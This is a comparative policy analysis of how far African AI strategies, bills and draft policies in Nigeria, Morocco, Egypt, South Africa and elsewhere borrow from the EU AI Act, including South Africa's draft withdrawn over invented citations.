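Nigerian legislators have been proposing AI laws since 2021. In Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, the earliest is a bill for an agency to regulate research on AI and robotics, which did not complete its passage. Parliament consolidated the bills introduced up to 2024 that December. Buza and Taha describe the later proposals:

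- HB 1810 would set up a national AI regulatory authority and combines four earlier proposals, one of them on harmonising AI rules across borders.
- SB 731 would create a National AI Commission.
- HB 2567 would create a general framework for the ethical development and use of AI.
- HB 2198 would cover AI in health care, including diagnostic tools.
- HB 2559 would require a performer's written consent for some uses of an AI copy of their voice or image.

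Several of these proposals conflict. If parliament passed both SB 731 and the digital economy bill, Nigeria would have a new AI commission as well as NITDA, and the two would need a division of powers.

The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill would move Nigeria away from the European approach. It would require foreign digital companies to store Nigerian users' data in the country and to get NITDA's approval for every transfer abroad. Companies that train AI on Nigerian data would have to pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund and carry out at least 30% of the related research in Nigeria. The AI Act has no comparable requirements. Adaramola points out that the approval rule may conflict with the Data Protection Act, whose provisions on transfers follow the GDPR.

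Regulators have already issued some binding rules on AI. A directive under the Data Protection Act, in effect since September 2025, requires organisations to test AI tools in a low-risk setting before deployment, monitor them afterwards and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough. From March 2028, the Central Bank will also require financial institutions to get a yearly independent check of the accuracy, fairness and bias of the AI models in their anti-money-laundering systems.

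Adetokunbo Abiola's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (allAfrica, 2026) describes a trader whose bank froze her account for two to three days after an unaudited AI system wrongly flagged her payments as fraud. Abiola contrasts Nigeria with the EU and the United Kingdom, where he says high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before use. But the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027, and the United Kingdom has no general AI law. Annex III of the EU AI Act also excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category, and Okoro and Radeljić's *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that fraud detection is not automatically high-risk. Copying the AI Act exactly would probably not have helped this trader, but regular checks by the Central Bank might have.

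### Morocco's "Digital X.0"

Morocco had no official guidance on AI in 2024, according to *AI regulation and policy in Africa*, a survey of the continent by Sulaiman, Olën and Bezuidenhout for the law firm Dentons. It has since adopted a roadmap called Morocco AI 2030 and drafted Digital X.0, a framework law for the whole digital sector. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the minister delegate for digital transition, presented the draft in autumn 2025. The General Secretariat of the Government, which checks bills before they go further, was reviewing it at the time, according to *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity* (Njoya, 2025).

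According to iAfrica, the draft's three priorities are data governance, digital identity and interoperability (the ability of public bodies' computer systems to exchange information). All three involve AI. CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty* adds that the law would set ethical and accountability principles for algorithms in government and business. Neither account mentions risk tiers, banned practices, fines or rules for general-purpose models.

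The headline of Amonimo's *Digital X.0* (2025) credits Morocco with having "set the standard" for AI governance. That was premature, because the government had not yet sent the draft law to parliament. In June 2026 Yilma and Mutung'u still placed Morocco among the countries considering AI legislation.

The type of law may limit how much it can copy from the EU's AI Act. Morocco's constitution allows parliament to pass framework laws on the basic objectives of the state's economic and social activity. Such laws usually set a direction and leave detailed duties to later legislation. A framework law could require algorithms to be fair and accountable, but the AI Act's conformity assessments and technical files would fit better in a later, more specific law.

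Morocco has stronger commercial reasons than most African countries to follow the EU. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, calls it a "market-alignment" country, one that keeps its data-protection law close to European norms and presents itself as an AI and data hub for companies that serve the EU. But his evidence concerns data protection, and neither Morocco's data-protection law nor its membership of Convention 108 shows where the AI provisions of Digital X.0 come from.

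The general principles CADE describes, which cover all algorithms in the public and private sectors, resemble the Council of Europe's AI convention more than the AI Act, because the convention also starts with principles rather than risk categories. The resemblance is too broad to identify a source, since UNESCO's Recommendation also starts with principles, and Morocco took part in adopting it as a UNESCO member. The emphasis on digital sovereignty points to domestic policy, and the combination of AI with digital identity and interoperability differs from the EU's approach, which regulates these subjects in separate laws.

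The five criteria therefore provide limited evidence of copying in Morocco. The draft appeared more than a year after the AI Act entered into force, so the dates allow copying. However, none of the published descriptions shows distinctive EU wording, an EU structure or a citation of the AI Act, and UNESCO is at least as likely a source for the principles.

### Egypt's strategies and charter

Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence to write its AI strategy and oversee how the government carries it out. The OECD's list dates the strategy's first edition to 2020, but Sidney says it was adopted in July 2021. Even if the later date is right, the drafters would have had only three months to study the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.

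The first edition gives little reason to think they did. Sulaiman and colleagues explain that its first phase focused on making Egypt a leader in regional cooperation and on developing AI with foreign partners. The second phase was to increase investment, public awareness and domestic skills. These aims have no counterpart in the AI Act. Adaramola includes Egypt among the countries that adopted a similar stance after the EU "took the lead" with its 2024 Act, but the Egyptian strategy predates the Act by about three years.

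The second edition covers 2025 to 2030 and is organised around governance, technology, data, infrastructure, the wider AI industry and skills. Buza and Taha report that a National AI Governance Framework now complements it. The AI Act was already law when the government launched this edition in January 2025, so the government could have borrowed from it. But five of the edition's six subjects concern the means to develop AI, and a heading such as "governance" is too general to show a European source.

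Between the two editions, in 2023, the national council issued the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI. It sets out non-binding guidance under five headings: human-centredness, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and security and safety. The most likely source is the OECD's Recommendation, which has five principles covering the same ground and which Egypt formally adhered to in 2021. By contrast, the EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* have seven requirements, with separate ones for privacy and environmental well-being. The Charter also states that humans must make the final decision, which is close to UNESCO's principle of "human oversight and determination".

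### Egypt's guidelines and possible AI law

The Egyptian government has also published *National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI*. The title's wording may come from the OECD rather than the EU. "Trustworthy AI" was the central phrase of the EU's 2019 guidelines, but the OECD's principles have the heading "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", which contains both adjectives in the Egyptian title.

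The title alone does not establish the origin of Egypt's guidelines, and a shared list of requirements would be better evidence of EU influence than a shared adjective. The EU's seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO groups its principles this way, so Egyptian guidelines with the same seven headings would almost certainly draw on the EU. If they distinguished providers from deployers or used the eight areas in Annex III, that would point to the AI Act itself. Yilma and Mutung'u cite the guidelines only as a sign that Egypt is thinking about legislation and do not compare them with either EU text.

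Egypt had AI guidance but no AI statute in June 2026, when Yilma and Mutung'u described legislation there as an idea under consideration. They argue that African states tend to adopt the EU's approach, but the two laws they use as evidence are Kenya's and Ethiopia's, so their argument does not necessarily hold for Egypt, Morocco or Nigeria.

Judged by the five criteria, Egypt's first strategy came too early to borrow significantly from the AI Act, but the later texts could have done so. Any similarities between the Charter and the Act more likely come from a common source, the OECD, and the known parts of the Charter's structure do not follow the Act. Egypt has no binding provision on frontier risks from the most capable models because none of its AI texts is a law. Its guidelines may recommend that developers test such models, but officials could not use them to compel a foreign developer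 to do so.

### Does the route affect how much EU text a country borrows?

Nigeria's broad digital bill contains a great deal of EU text, but little of it is about AI. Its definition of a trust service, such as the issuing of digital certificates, is almost identical to the one in the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification (eIDAS). Its requirements for a secure electronic time stamp follow the same regulation, including an accurate time source "linked to Coordinated Universal Time". The bill's limits on the liability of internet companies also use the EU's three categories of mere conduit, caching and hosting.

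The drafters were clearly willing to copy the EU, but in the AI chapter they relied on Brazilian, British and Nigerian texts. One explanation is that the EU's rules on electronic signatures had been in use for years, whereas the high-risk part of the AI Act was new and untested. Another is that the AI Act's high-risk chapter would lose most of its content if cut to fit the 2025 bill, which has only seven sections on regulating AI and eight on testing it in sandboxes.

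A short chapter can still bring in EU rules later. NITDA could issue a regulation adopting Annex III as its list of high-risk uses, without another vote in parliament. Morocco's framework law could have the same effect if it leaves the details to later rules. Comparing only the main statutes would then underestimate the EU's influence.

Egypt can use voluntary guidelines to adopt an EU list of values without creating a regulator, a register or a system of fines. If it waits until after December 2027 to legislate, it will be able to see how the EU's high-risk duties work in practice, which Kenyan and Nigerian drafters could not. Egypt might then copy more or less of the Act, depending on whether it has proved workable.

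A separate AI law gives drafters room to import a whole foreign system, but that system need not be the EU's. Kenya and Angola both drafted separate AI laws. Kenya took its definitions and risk tiers from the EU, while Angola followed a Chinese proposal.

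## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

As of December 2026, South Africa has no national AI policy or AI law in force. The government published a draft policy in April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained sources that do not exist. The draft is still useful for comparison because the drafters named several of their foreign models, including the AI Act.

### From discussion document to withdrawal

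Work on the policy began in 2020, with self-regulation in the meantime, according to iAfrica's *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027*. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released a discussion document in April 2024, then a National AI Policy Framework, dated August 2024, which drew 32 submissions. The department based its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on the Framework, those submissions and consultations within government.

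The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment and said the policy aimed to spread the benefits and risks of AI evenly across society and generations (SAnews, *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment*, 2026). The department published the draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond.

Journalists at the news site News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals in the draft's reference list were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) says at least 10% of the academic references were invented. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that staff had included AI-generated citations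 without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared only on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

Malatsi did not object to the draft's regulatory approach, so the withdrawal is not evidence that South Africa rejected European rules. The invented sources are also little help in tracing where the draft's rules came from, because the footnotes stop before the governance chapters and the drafters did not link any source in the reference list to a particular regulatory proposal.

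### Risk levels without a list of bans

The department planned to regulate AI according to four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, medium and low. The top two labels match those commonly used for the AI Act, whose lower tiers are limited and minimal risk. The drafters did not define any of the four levels.

| Subject | South Africa's draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No list | Nine practices in Article 5 |
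| High-risk uses | Scattered examples, such as credit scoring, policing, health care, water systems and energy grids | Eight areas in Annex III, plus products under Annex I |
| Checks on high-risk systems | Independent certification, with licences as an option | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider |
| Impact on human rights | Assessments for "all AI systems" in one passage, with a focus on high-risk uses | Assessments by some deployers of high-risk systems |
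| Compensation | A public fund for cases where liability is unclear | No rules on compensation |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The draft's passage on children came closest to one of the EU's bans. It called for preventing AI systems from exploiting children's behaviour for commercial gain, for example through predatory advertising or games designed to increase screen time. Unlike the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, the proposal did not require significant harm, so it could have covered an app that merely persuaded children to buy virtual stickers. The draft did not mention social scoring or biometric identification by police.

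Independent certification could also have been stricter than the EU's system. Under the AI Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants can normally assess its own product. If South Africa had classed the same software as high-risk, an outside body would have had to certify it. But the drafters left the certification standards for later, and deliberately kept the wording open-ended so that industry and other experts could help settle the definitions.

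The timetable was unrealistic. The department wanted to finish the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft appeared. It planned to apply the main high-risk rules in 2026/27. South African companies would then have faced such rules before companies in the EU, which has postponed its own.

### A central regulator and the existing ones

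In February 2026, officials had described a different structure to parliament. Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reports that they had decided against a single AI regulator and would divide oversight among existing authorities. The law firm compared this with the approach in Britain and India and called it a departure from the AI Act.

The April draft kept the existing authorities but added an AI Regulatory Authority to audit systems, monitor compliance and issue certificates. It also proposed six other bodies:

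- a National AI Commission to coordinate policy
- an AI Ethics Board
- an ombudsperson to hear challenges to AI decisions
- a National AI Safety Institute
- an insurance fund
- a centre to monitor public services using AI

Some roles would have overlapped. If a bank used AI to refuse a loan, the Information Regulator would have overseen the use of personal data and the financial regulators would have overseen the bank. The AI Regulatory Authority could have audited the system for fairness, and the customer could have complained to the ombudsperson. The department proposed a forum to coordinate the regulators but did not say whose decision would prevail if they disagreed. The department called the new authority a "council" in one passage and suggested in another that the Ethics Board, which was supposed to enforce ethical rules, could be a non-profit company.

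The AI Act also lets countries use existing regulators, so South Africa's combination of central and sector regulators is weak evidence for or against copying. The ombudsperson and the insurance fund depart more clearly from the Act, which creates neither.

### What the drafters took from abroad

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote that the policy drew "some inspiration" from the AI Act, and elsewhere called for an approach like the Act's, with stricter rules for high-risk uses. This is explicit citation, one of the five criteria for copying, and the dates also fit. The influence appears to be limited to the general idea of risk levels. The drafters cited no article of the Act, and the only EU document in their reference list is the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, published a year before it proposed the Act.

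The policy's definition of AI is further evidence against close copying. It describes AI as a "multidisciplinary field" that aims to develop intelligent agents, and omits the phrase "machine-based system", which is in both the OECD and EU definitions.

The draft was more direct about two other EU laws. It recommended the GDPR as a model for data protection and called for South Africa to apply provisions of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce their risks and undergo independent audits. The draft proposed these duties for "platform distributors" without setting a minimum size, so the duties might have covered a small local website as well as Facebook.

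American sources were about as prominent. The department recommended the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The closest match in wording, however, is with Microsoft. The draft's six "key principles of responsible AI" are the same as Microsoft's own, in the same order: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

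Two other ideas match Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. One is to regulate AI at three levels: applications, models and infrastructure. The other is to build "safety brakes" into critical systems. The department did not credit Microsoft, but it listed the company's South African branch among those that commented on the 2024 Framework. Microsoft's text may have reached the drafters that way.

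The draft mentioned China only as a source of hardware. The department wanted to reduce South Africa's dependence on American and Chinese equipment because of the rivalry between the two countries. The draft did not mention Britain, so the resemblance Baker McKenzie saw in February may have come from the way South Africa already divides work among its regulators.

The drafters gave the OECD more space than any of these countries. They quoted a whole paragraph of its principles on human rights and told readers to apply the policy's guidelines in line with that paragraph. They also cited UNESCO and the African Union's Continental Strategy.

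The department explained its choices by comparing four approaches. Putting ethics first would suit a country with a history of unfair treatment but might slow innovation. Flexible regulation could attract start-ups but was not part of South Africa's regulatory tradition and might miss some risks. Focusing on economic growth could create jobs but widen inequality. Following global standards could attract foreign investment, but those standards might not fit local needs. The department recommended combining all four in a mix that varied by sector, which postponed most of the difficult choices.

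The draft said that local standards benchmarked against global ones should be considered "legal and enforceable, even as they change internationally". This could have given foreign rules more influence than the rest of the draft suggested. A policy cannot create such a rule by itself, but if a later law had done so and used the AI Act as a benchmark, an EU amendment to the Act might have changed the duties of South African companies without a vote in the South African parliament.

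### Advanced models and safety

The department wrote that some "highly capable AI foundation models" present unpredictable risks and require different regulatory thresholds. It put this passage in the chapter on research and innovation, not the one on safety, and left the thresholds to "further policy development". In its 2023 paper, Microsoft used the same term and proposed that governments license these models.

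The draft had nothing comparable to Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act. It did not set a computing threshold or require developers to notify the government of large models or protect them against theft. It mentioned red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but only as one option under flexible regulation. It did not discuss biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI.

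The proposed National AI Safety Institute would have written guidelines and "playbooks" and worked with similar institutes abroad on the science of AI safety. The AI Act does not require countries to set up such an institute. Britain opened the first one in 2023 and several other governments followed, so the idea probably came from outside EU law. The draft gave the institute no power to inspect a model or stop its release.

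The drafters also wanted human oversight of important AI decisions, especially in generative AI. They included reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. This can make a chatbot more helpful or less offensive, but it does not put a person in charge of later decisions. A hospital could use a model trained this way without anyone checking its advice on a patient.

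### The Constitution, apartheid and existing law

South Africa's Constitution was the draft's main legal foundation. The drafters listed the sections of the Bill of Rights that AI must not violate, including equality, dignity and privacy. Oddly, they left the rights to life, property, housing and access to courts off this list and mentioned them only as rights that AI may advance. The omission would not have affected those rights, because a government policy cannot limit the Constitution.

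Some rules that might look European could also come from South Africa's Constitution. Section 33 entitles people to written reasons when an administrative decision harms their rights. If an official used AI to reject an application for a social grant, the applicant could rely on this right even if South Africa had not copied the AI Act's right to an explanation. South Africa also already had a rule on automated decisions in section 71 of POPIA, its data-protection law. The draft proposed to build on that rule, although it descends from the EU's 1995 Directive.

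Much of the policy's content that has no counterpart in the AI Act was meant to redress apartheid. The drafters traced unequal access to education and jobs to apartheid and wanted AI policy to reduce that inequality. They proposed to use AI to help redistribute assets and allocate land, and to make it easier for the government to buy from start-ups owned by women and young people. They also wanted to prevent a repeat of "colonial-era data extraction", meaning foreign companies profiting from local data. The AI Act can require a developer to look for bias in a lending system, but it does not aim to change who owns land or businesses.

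The proposed AI compensation fund also followed a local model, South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured in traffic accidents and gets most of its money from a levy on fuel. The AI fund would have paid people harmed by AI when it was hard to determine who was liable. The department did not say who would finance it.

South Africa already had regulators that could take on new duties, so the drafters could add them without importing the AI Act's institutions. The communications regulator, ICASA, would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems used by the companies it licenses, and the Competition Commission would have dealt with fairness in digital markets. A country with few working regulators might find the EU's ready-made system more useful. But strong institutions do not fully explain the policy's approach. The department still wanted seven new bodies,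 and its vague use of the AI Act may be due as much to hurried drafting as to confidence in South African law.

### The redraft

The Cabinet endorsed the withdrawal in June. Its spokesperson said reworking the policy would ensure that it achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The new version may therefore change the policy's content as well as its reference list.

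Malatsi had appointed an independent panel of seven experts by late May, when the department suspended two officials over the affair, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). The panel advises the department, which is redrafting the policy. ITWeb reported that the department planned to send the new draft to the Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. Members of the parliamentary committee overseeing the department were dissatisfied with its account of what went wrong.

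The schedule has since slipped. In September, Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that Malatsi wanted the draft to reach the Cabinet by the end of March 2027. A month later, van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, gave the same target. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, instead describes March as the earliest date for Cabinet approval. Public comment can begin only after that approval.

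In November, officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

South Africans disagree about whether the country needs an AI law. DLA Piper recommends using existing legislation where possible. Nokuthula Olorunju, a legal scholar at the University of Cape Town, argues in her doctoral thesis for binding AI rules based on the Constitution, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). The mobile operator Vodacom wants lighter rules than the EU's, van Rooyen (2026) reports in *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*.

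A dedicated act would require the government to decide matters that the withdrawn draft avoided, such as which practices to ban and how heavily to fine companies. The EU's AI Act already lists banned practices and sets fines, so a bill could end up closer to EU law than the draft policy was. Members of parliament could also start from the Constitution, as Olorunju proposes, and base rules for public bodies and companies on the rights that South African courts already enforce.

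## How European rules reach African drafters, and whether borrowing works

European rules can influence African AI policy through trade, through aid and advice to governments, and through imitation by drafters who need a model quickly. Evidence of contact with Europe is easy to find. A contract with a European bank puts pressure on a company, and a German grant gives advisers access to a ministry, but neither proves that the government adopted an EU rule.

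### Trade with Europe

Okoro and Radeljić examined the trade route in October 2026 by asking how the AI Act affects banks, financial-technology companies (fintechs) and other firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They chose these countries for their differences and do not present them as typical of Africa. After analysing the Act and reviewing public documents, they applied the same four business scenarios to each country: a fintech that supplies an EU bank, an African bank that buys European software, an African company in an EU supply chain, and a multinational group whose subsidiaries share one AI system.

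They distinguish four kinds of exposure to the Act.

| Exposure | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The Act itself applies to the company | An EU lender uses a credit score produced in Lagos |
| Contractual | A customer, vendor or parent company writes AI duties into an agreement | A data-labelling firm in Nairobi must let its EU client audit its work |
| Market access | Evidence of AI governance becomes a practical condition for doing business | An EU bank turns down a supplier that has no test results to show |
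| Supervisory or reputational | Regulators, investors or customers worry about a company's use of AI, even if the Act may not apply | An investor asks a Johannesburg bank how it checks its AI for bias |

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a fintech in Lagos develops a credit-scoring system, runs it in Nigeria and sends the scores to a lender in Germany. The fintech may count as a provider, and a system that scores individuals' creditworthiness is normally high-risk. The fintech would then have the same high-risk duties as a German provider. If it sold scores only to Nigerian banks for use in Nigeria, this rule would not apply to it.

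The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to December 2027, although Okoro and Radeljić write that the high-risk duties began to apply in August 2026. The Lagos company therefore does not have to meet them yet, but its German client could already demand similar evidence by contract.

The Act also does not explain in detail when an output is "used" in the EU. For example, a manager in Paris might see Kenyan credit scores on a company-wide dashboard without basing any decision on them. Okoro and Radeljić leave such cases open, but they think the Act could apply if a person in the EU reviewed the score before making a decision, because the score might inform that decision.

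The EU classification was the same in all four countries because it depends on the company's role, the system's purpose and where people use the output. The countries differed in the existing rules and controls that companies could build on. South African banks, for instance, have established governance and outsourcing controls, and Kenyan lenders already follow rules on digital credit.

A Nigerian exporter could have to comply with the AI Act even if Nigeria had no AI law, so a company's compliance is not evidence that its country has copied the Act. Okoro and Radeljić advise African regulators not to copy the Act into national law. They recommend guidance on how existing privacy, banking and cybersecurity rules can help companies meet common requirements, such as checking their suppliers.

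Their study cannot show how common these pressures are. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the evidence does not include interviews or confidential contracts.

Trade could still change national law if companies that follow the Act asked their own governments to adopt similar rules. In *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, Musoni (2024) thought African AI companies and multinationals would probably lobby for laws that mirror the Act, so they could work more easily in both markets. Two Kenyan lawyers in Mwanaspoti's *How EU law will impact AI regulation in Africa* also expect market forces to move many African countries towards EU-aligned rules. They may have a commercial interest in this forecast, since they add that companies will need expert advice. Neither piece names an AI law that came about this way, and Vodacom has publicly lobbied for lighter rules.

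### European aid and its competitors

European organisations have helped several African governments with AI policy. Musoni says that GIZ's FAIR Forward programme and the AU–EU D4D Hub, a joint project on digital development, played a "crucial role" in countries including Rwanda, Benin, Senegal and Tunisia. She gives the same credit to UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and The Future Society, but does not specify which organisation worked on which text.

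In Ghana, European aid may have encouraged talk of legislation. In a 2023 NorvanReports article, *Europe won't dictate the terms on Global AI*, the analyst Bright Simons linked reports that Ghanaian parliamentarians might propose an AI law to consultations that GIZ had funded in various African countries. Three years later, Ghana has announced an Emerging Technologies Bill but has not decided whether the bill will resemble the AI Act.

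Europe is one of several outside sources of support, and the visible effects on African texts vary.

| Supporter | Documented involvement | Visible effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | GIZ supported Rwanda's policy and Ghana's first strategy | No EU rule appears in the public summary of Rwanda's policy |
| UNESCO | Supported the African Union's Strategy and Zimbabwe's | The AU recommends UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment |
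| UNDP | Supplied the consultation method for Mauritius's current strategy | The regulatory approach is closest to Britain's |
| US companies | Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create a workshop for Nigeria's strategy | The strategy cites a Google report as a guide |
| Britain | Supported an OECD workshop for officials from 12 African countries | None known from the workshop, though Nigeria's digital economy bill copies parts of a British bill |
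| China | No known support for drafting an AI law | Angola's draft closely follows a Chinese proposal |

Foreign funding doesn't reliably predict which rules a government copies. Angola's draft and Nigeria's bill contain some of the clearest borrowing from China and Britain, but neither has a known sponsor in those countries. Rwanda accepted German support and then published a policy summary that contained no visible EU rules. Drafters can read foreign laws online, so aid may do more to persuade a government to write an AI policy than to determine its wording.

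The closest documented link between a sponsor and an African AI strategy or law involves Google, an American company. According to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, Nigerian officials described their strategy as "consistent with" and "guided" by a Google report. That report recommends that governments adopt "cloud-first" policies, which would benefit Google's cloud business. Google also committed $2.1 million to help carry out the strategy. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it concerns cloud policy rather than AI law, and Google's role does not explain where Nigeria's later bill got its rules.

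Support can also be hard to attribute to one country. Just Security reports that UNESCO gave Zimbabwe technical help with its strategy and that a US foundation paid for it.

The best-documented recent case of alleged Chinese pressure concerns a digital-rights conference rather than AI law. Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Norm Setting in Africa's Digital Present* says that the organisers of RightsCon, planned for Zambia in May 2026, had to cancel it after China reportedly pressured the Zambian government.

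Conferences can spread ideas through non-binding texts. In June 2025, a meeting in Germany adopted the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI, which CIPIT's *Harnessing AI Responsibly* presents as a response to many of the challenges facing poorer countries. The declaration calls for human-centred and rights-based governance. If a later African policy used the same language, that language could have come from the declaration as easily as from the AI Act.

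### Why drafters imitate

The African Union wrote its Continental Strategy under time pressure, partly for diplomatic reasons. Yilma and Wodajo quote a July 2024 speech in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, said the Strategy would serve as an "advocacy instrument" for Africa. The United Nations was negotiating its Global Digital Compact, and the AU wanted a common position before UN member states adopted it that September. Yilma and Wodajo call the drafting rushed and opaque, and think that fear of missing out prompted much of Africa's recent AI policy.

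The OECD gave the drafters a convenient source of ideas. It met with the AU in March 2024, four months before the Strategy was adopted, and people drafting the text attended. One reported benefit was the timely sharing of best practices. This supports Yilma and Wodajo's view that much of the Strategy follows Western organisations, but the OECD is separate from the EU, and the Strategy contains little that is specific to the AI Act.

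They also argue that the AU has given governments a reason to look to Europe, because its Strategy sets out no clear African model and mentions the AI Act as an example of best practice. The AU's Malabo Convention on data protection is a precedent, since most member states were slow to ratify it and many modelled their own laws on European ones.

Other scholars emphasise prestige. In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) uses the term "normative mimicry" for adopting outside models without adapting them much to African legal traditions. He sees it as a continuation of colonial hierarchies. Yilma and Wodajo summarise a study of six North African countries by George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl, which found growing alignment with Europe and North America. The study raises the possibility of "mimetic isomorphism", in which organisations model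 themselves on others they consider legitimate.

The dates don't support some of these claims. *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* describes African efforts as possible mimicry and says that regional approaches tend to follow the AI Act, citing Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and South Africa. But Mauritius published its first strategy more than two years before the European Commission proposed the Act.

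Convenience explains better than prestige why Angola's draft follows a proposal by Chinese academics that China had not enacted, and why Nigeria's bill uses parts of a private member's bill that lapsed in Britain. The Chinese proposal and the British bill gave drafters ready-made clauses on a subject where few existed. But no one appears to have published interviews with the drafters, so their motives can only be inferred.

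African networks could make such borrowing less necessary. Qhala Trust's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* describes classes in late 2025 and early 2026 that encouraged senior officials in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya to design "Africa-first" rules. These networks can also spread international models. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* covers both training in responsible AI and work to put UNESCO's Recommendation into practice.

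### Pressure for lighter rules

The clearest case of the United States using trade to influence African law concerns copyright. Just Security reports that the US Trade Representative threatened to withdraw trade benefits covering $2.38 billion from South Africa over a copyright bill, even though the bill's fair-use rules were modelled on American law. An African government that depends on exports to the United States might fear similar treatment if it adopted strict rules for American AI companies. No such threat over an African AI law appears to be public.

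The headline of Gichana's article on Kenya's Bill mentions "geopolitical pressure", but the article describes none. Gichana argues that Kenya's existing regulators could do much of the proposed AI Commissioner's work. The central bank, for example, already supervises new technology in banking.

Industry pressure is easier to document. In October 2026, Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans published the policy paper *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent's realities* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the paper starts from human rights and principles such as transparency and human oversight. Its main practical proposal is to regulate in phases, so that rules develop with the technology and regulators' capacity. The paper also recommends that African countries agree on common principles, terms and risk classifications, which each country could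 adapt.

Van Rooyen describes this as a lighter rulebook than the EU's, but the AI Act also classifies risks and came into effect in stages. The EU set dates for those stages, although it later postponed some. Under Vodacom and Bowmans' approach, a government that never funded its regulator might never reach the stricter phases.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Bowmans advises businesses on regulation. Vodacom operates in eight African markets, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group and African Union Commission discuss developing digital infrastructure and AI*, so common terms and lighter duties would reduce its costs. Its head of external affairs, Ayman Essam, has also discussed AI with the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, whose predecessor oversaw the Continental Strategy.

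The argument may still be right despite this interest. The Kenyan senators who opposed the AI Bill also worried about heavy rules, mainly because of the burden on start-ups. A start-up with five employees has a stronger case for lighter rules than a large telecoms group with its own lawyers.

### The case against copying the EU

Yilma and Mutung'u make the best-known case against copying the AI Act. They object to African governments adopting the EU's approach before working out what AI is doing in their own countries. They still think Africa needs AI laws, and they do not consider the EU's approach bad in itself.

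Their first concern is that governments do not enforce the digital laws they already have. Many African countries passed data-protection laws without setting up a regulator or giving it enough money, and an AI law could go unenforced in the same way. Yilma and Wodajo warn that African governments will be "settling for less" than other regions if they stop at strategies. The two positions are compatible, because a law without a working regulator would not provide the governance that Yilma and Wodajo want.

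Yilma and Mutung'u also argue that European laws are written for conditions that many African countries lack, such as mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. A right to complain about an automated loan decision is of little use to a borrower who has never heard of the regulator. They suggest that this mismatch may explain why data-protection law is poorly enforced.

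Their third objection is that a borrowed law can miss local harms. They want drafters to ask who controls African users' data, who benefits when governments use AI in welfare or policing, and who suffers when it fails. One of their examples is automated content moderation, which works poorly in African languages.

CIPESA, an African digital-policy organisation, warned in its comments on Kenya's draft guidance on AI and emerging technologies that rules for business software could miss the social-media algorithms that affect most people's daily lives. The EU regulates these algorithms mainly through the Digital Services Act, so a country that copied only the AI Act would have a gap that the EU does not. Just Security draws attention to Kenyan workers who label data for foreign AI companies for $1.32 to $2 an hour. The AI Act has rules on the quality of training data but none on the pay or mental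 health of the people who prepare it.

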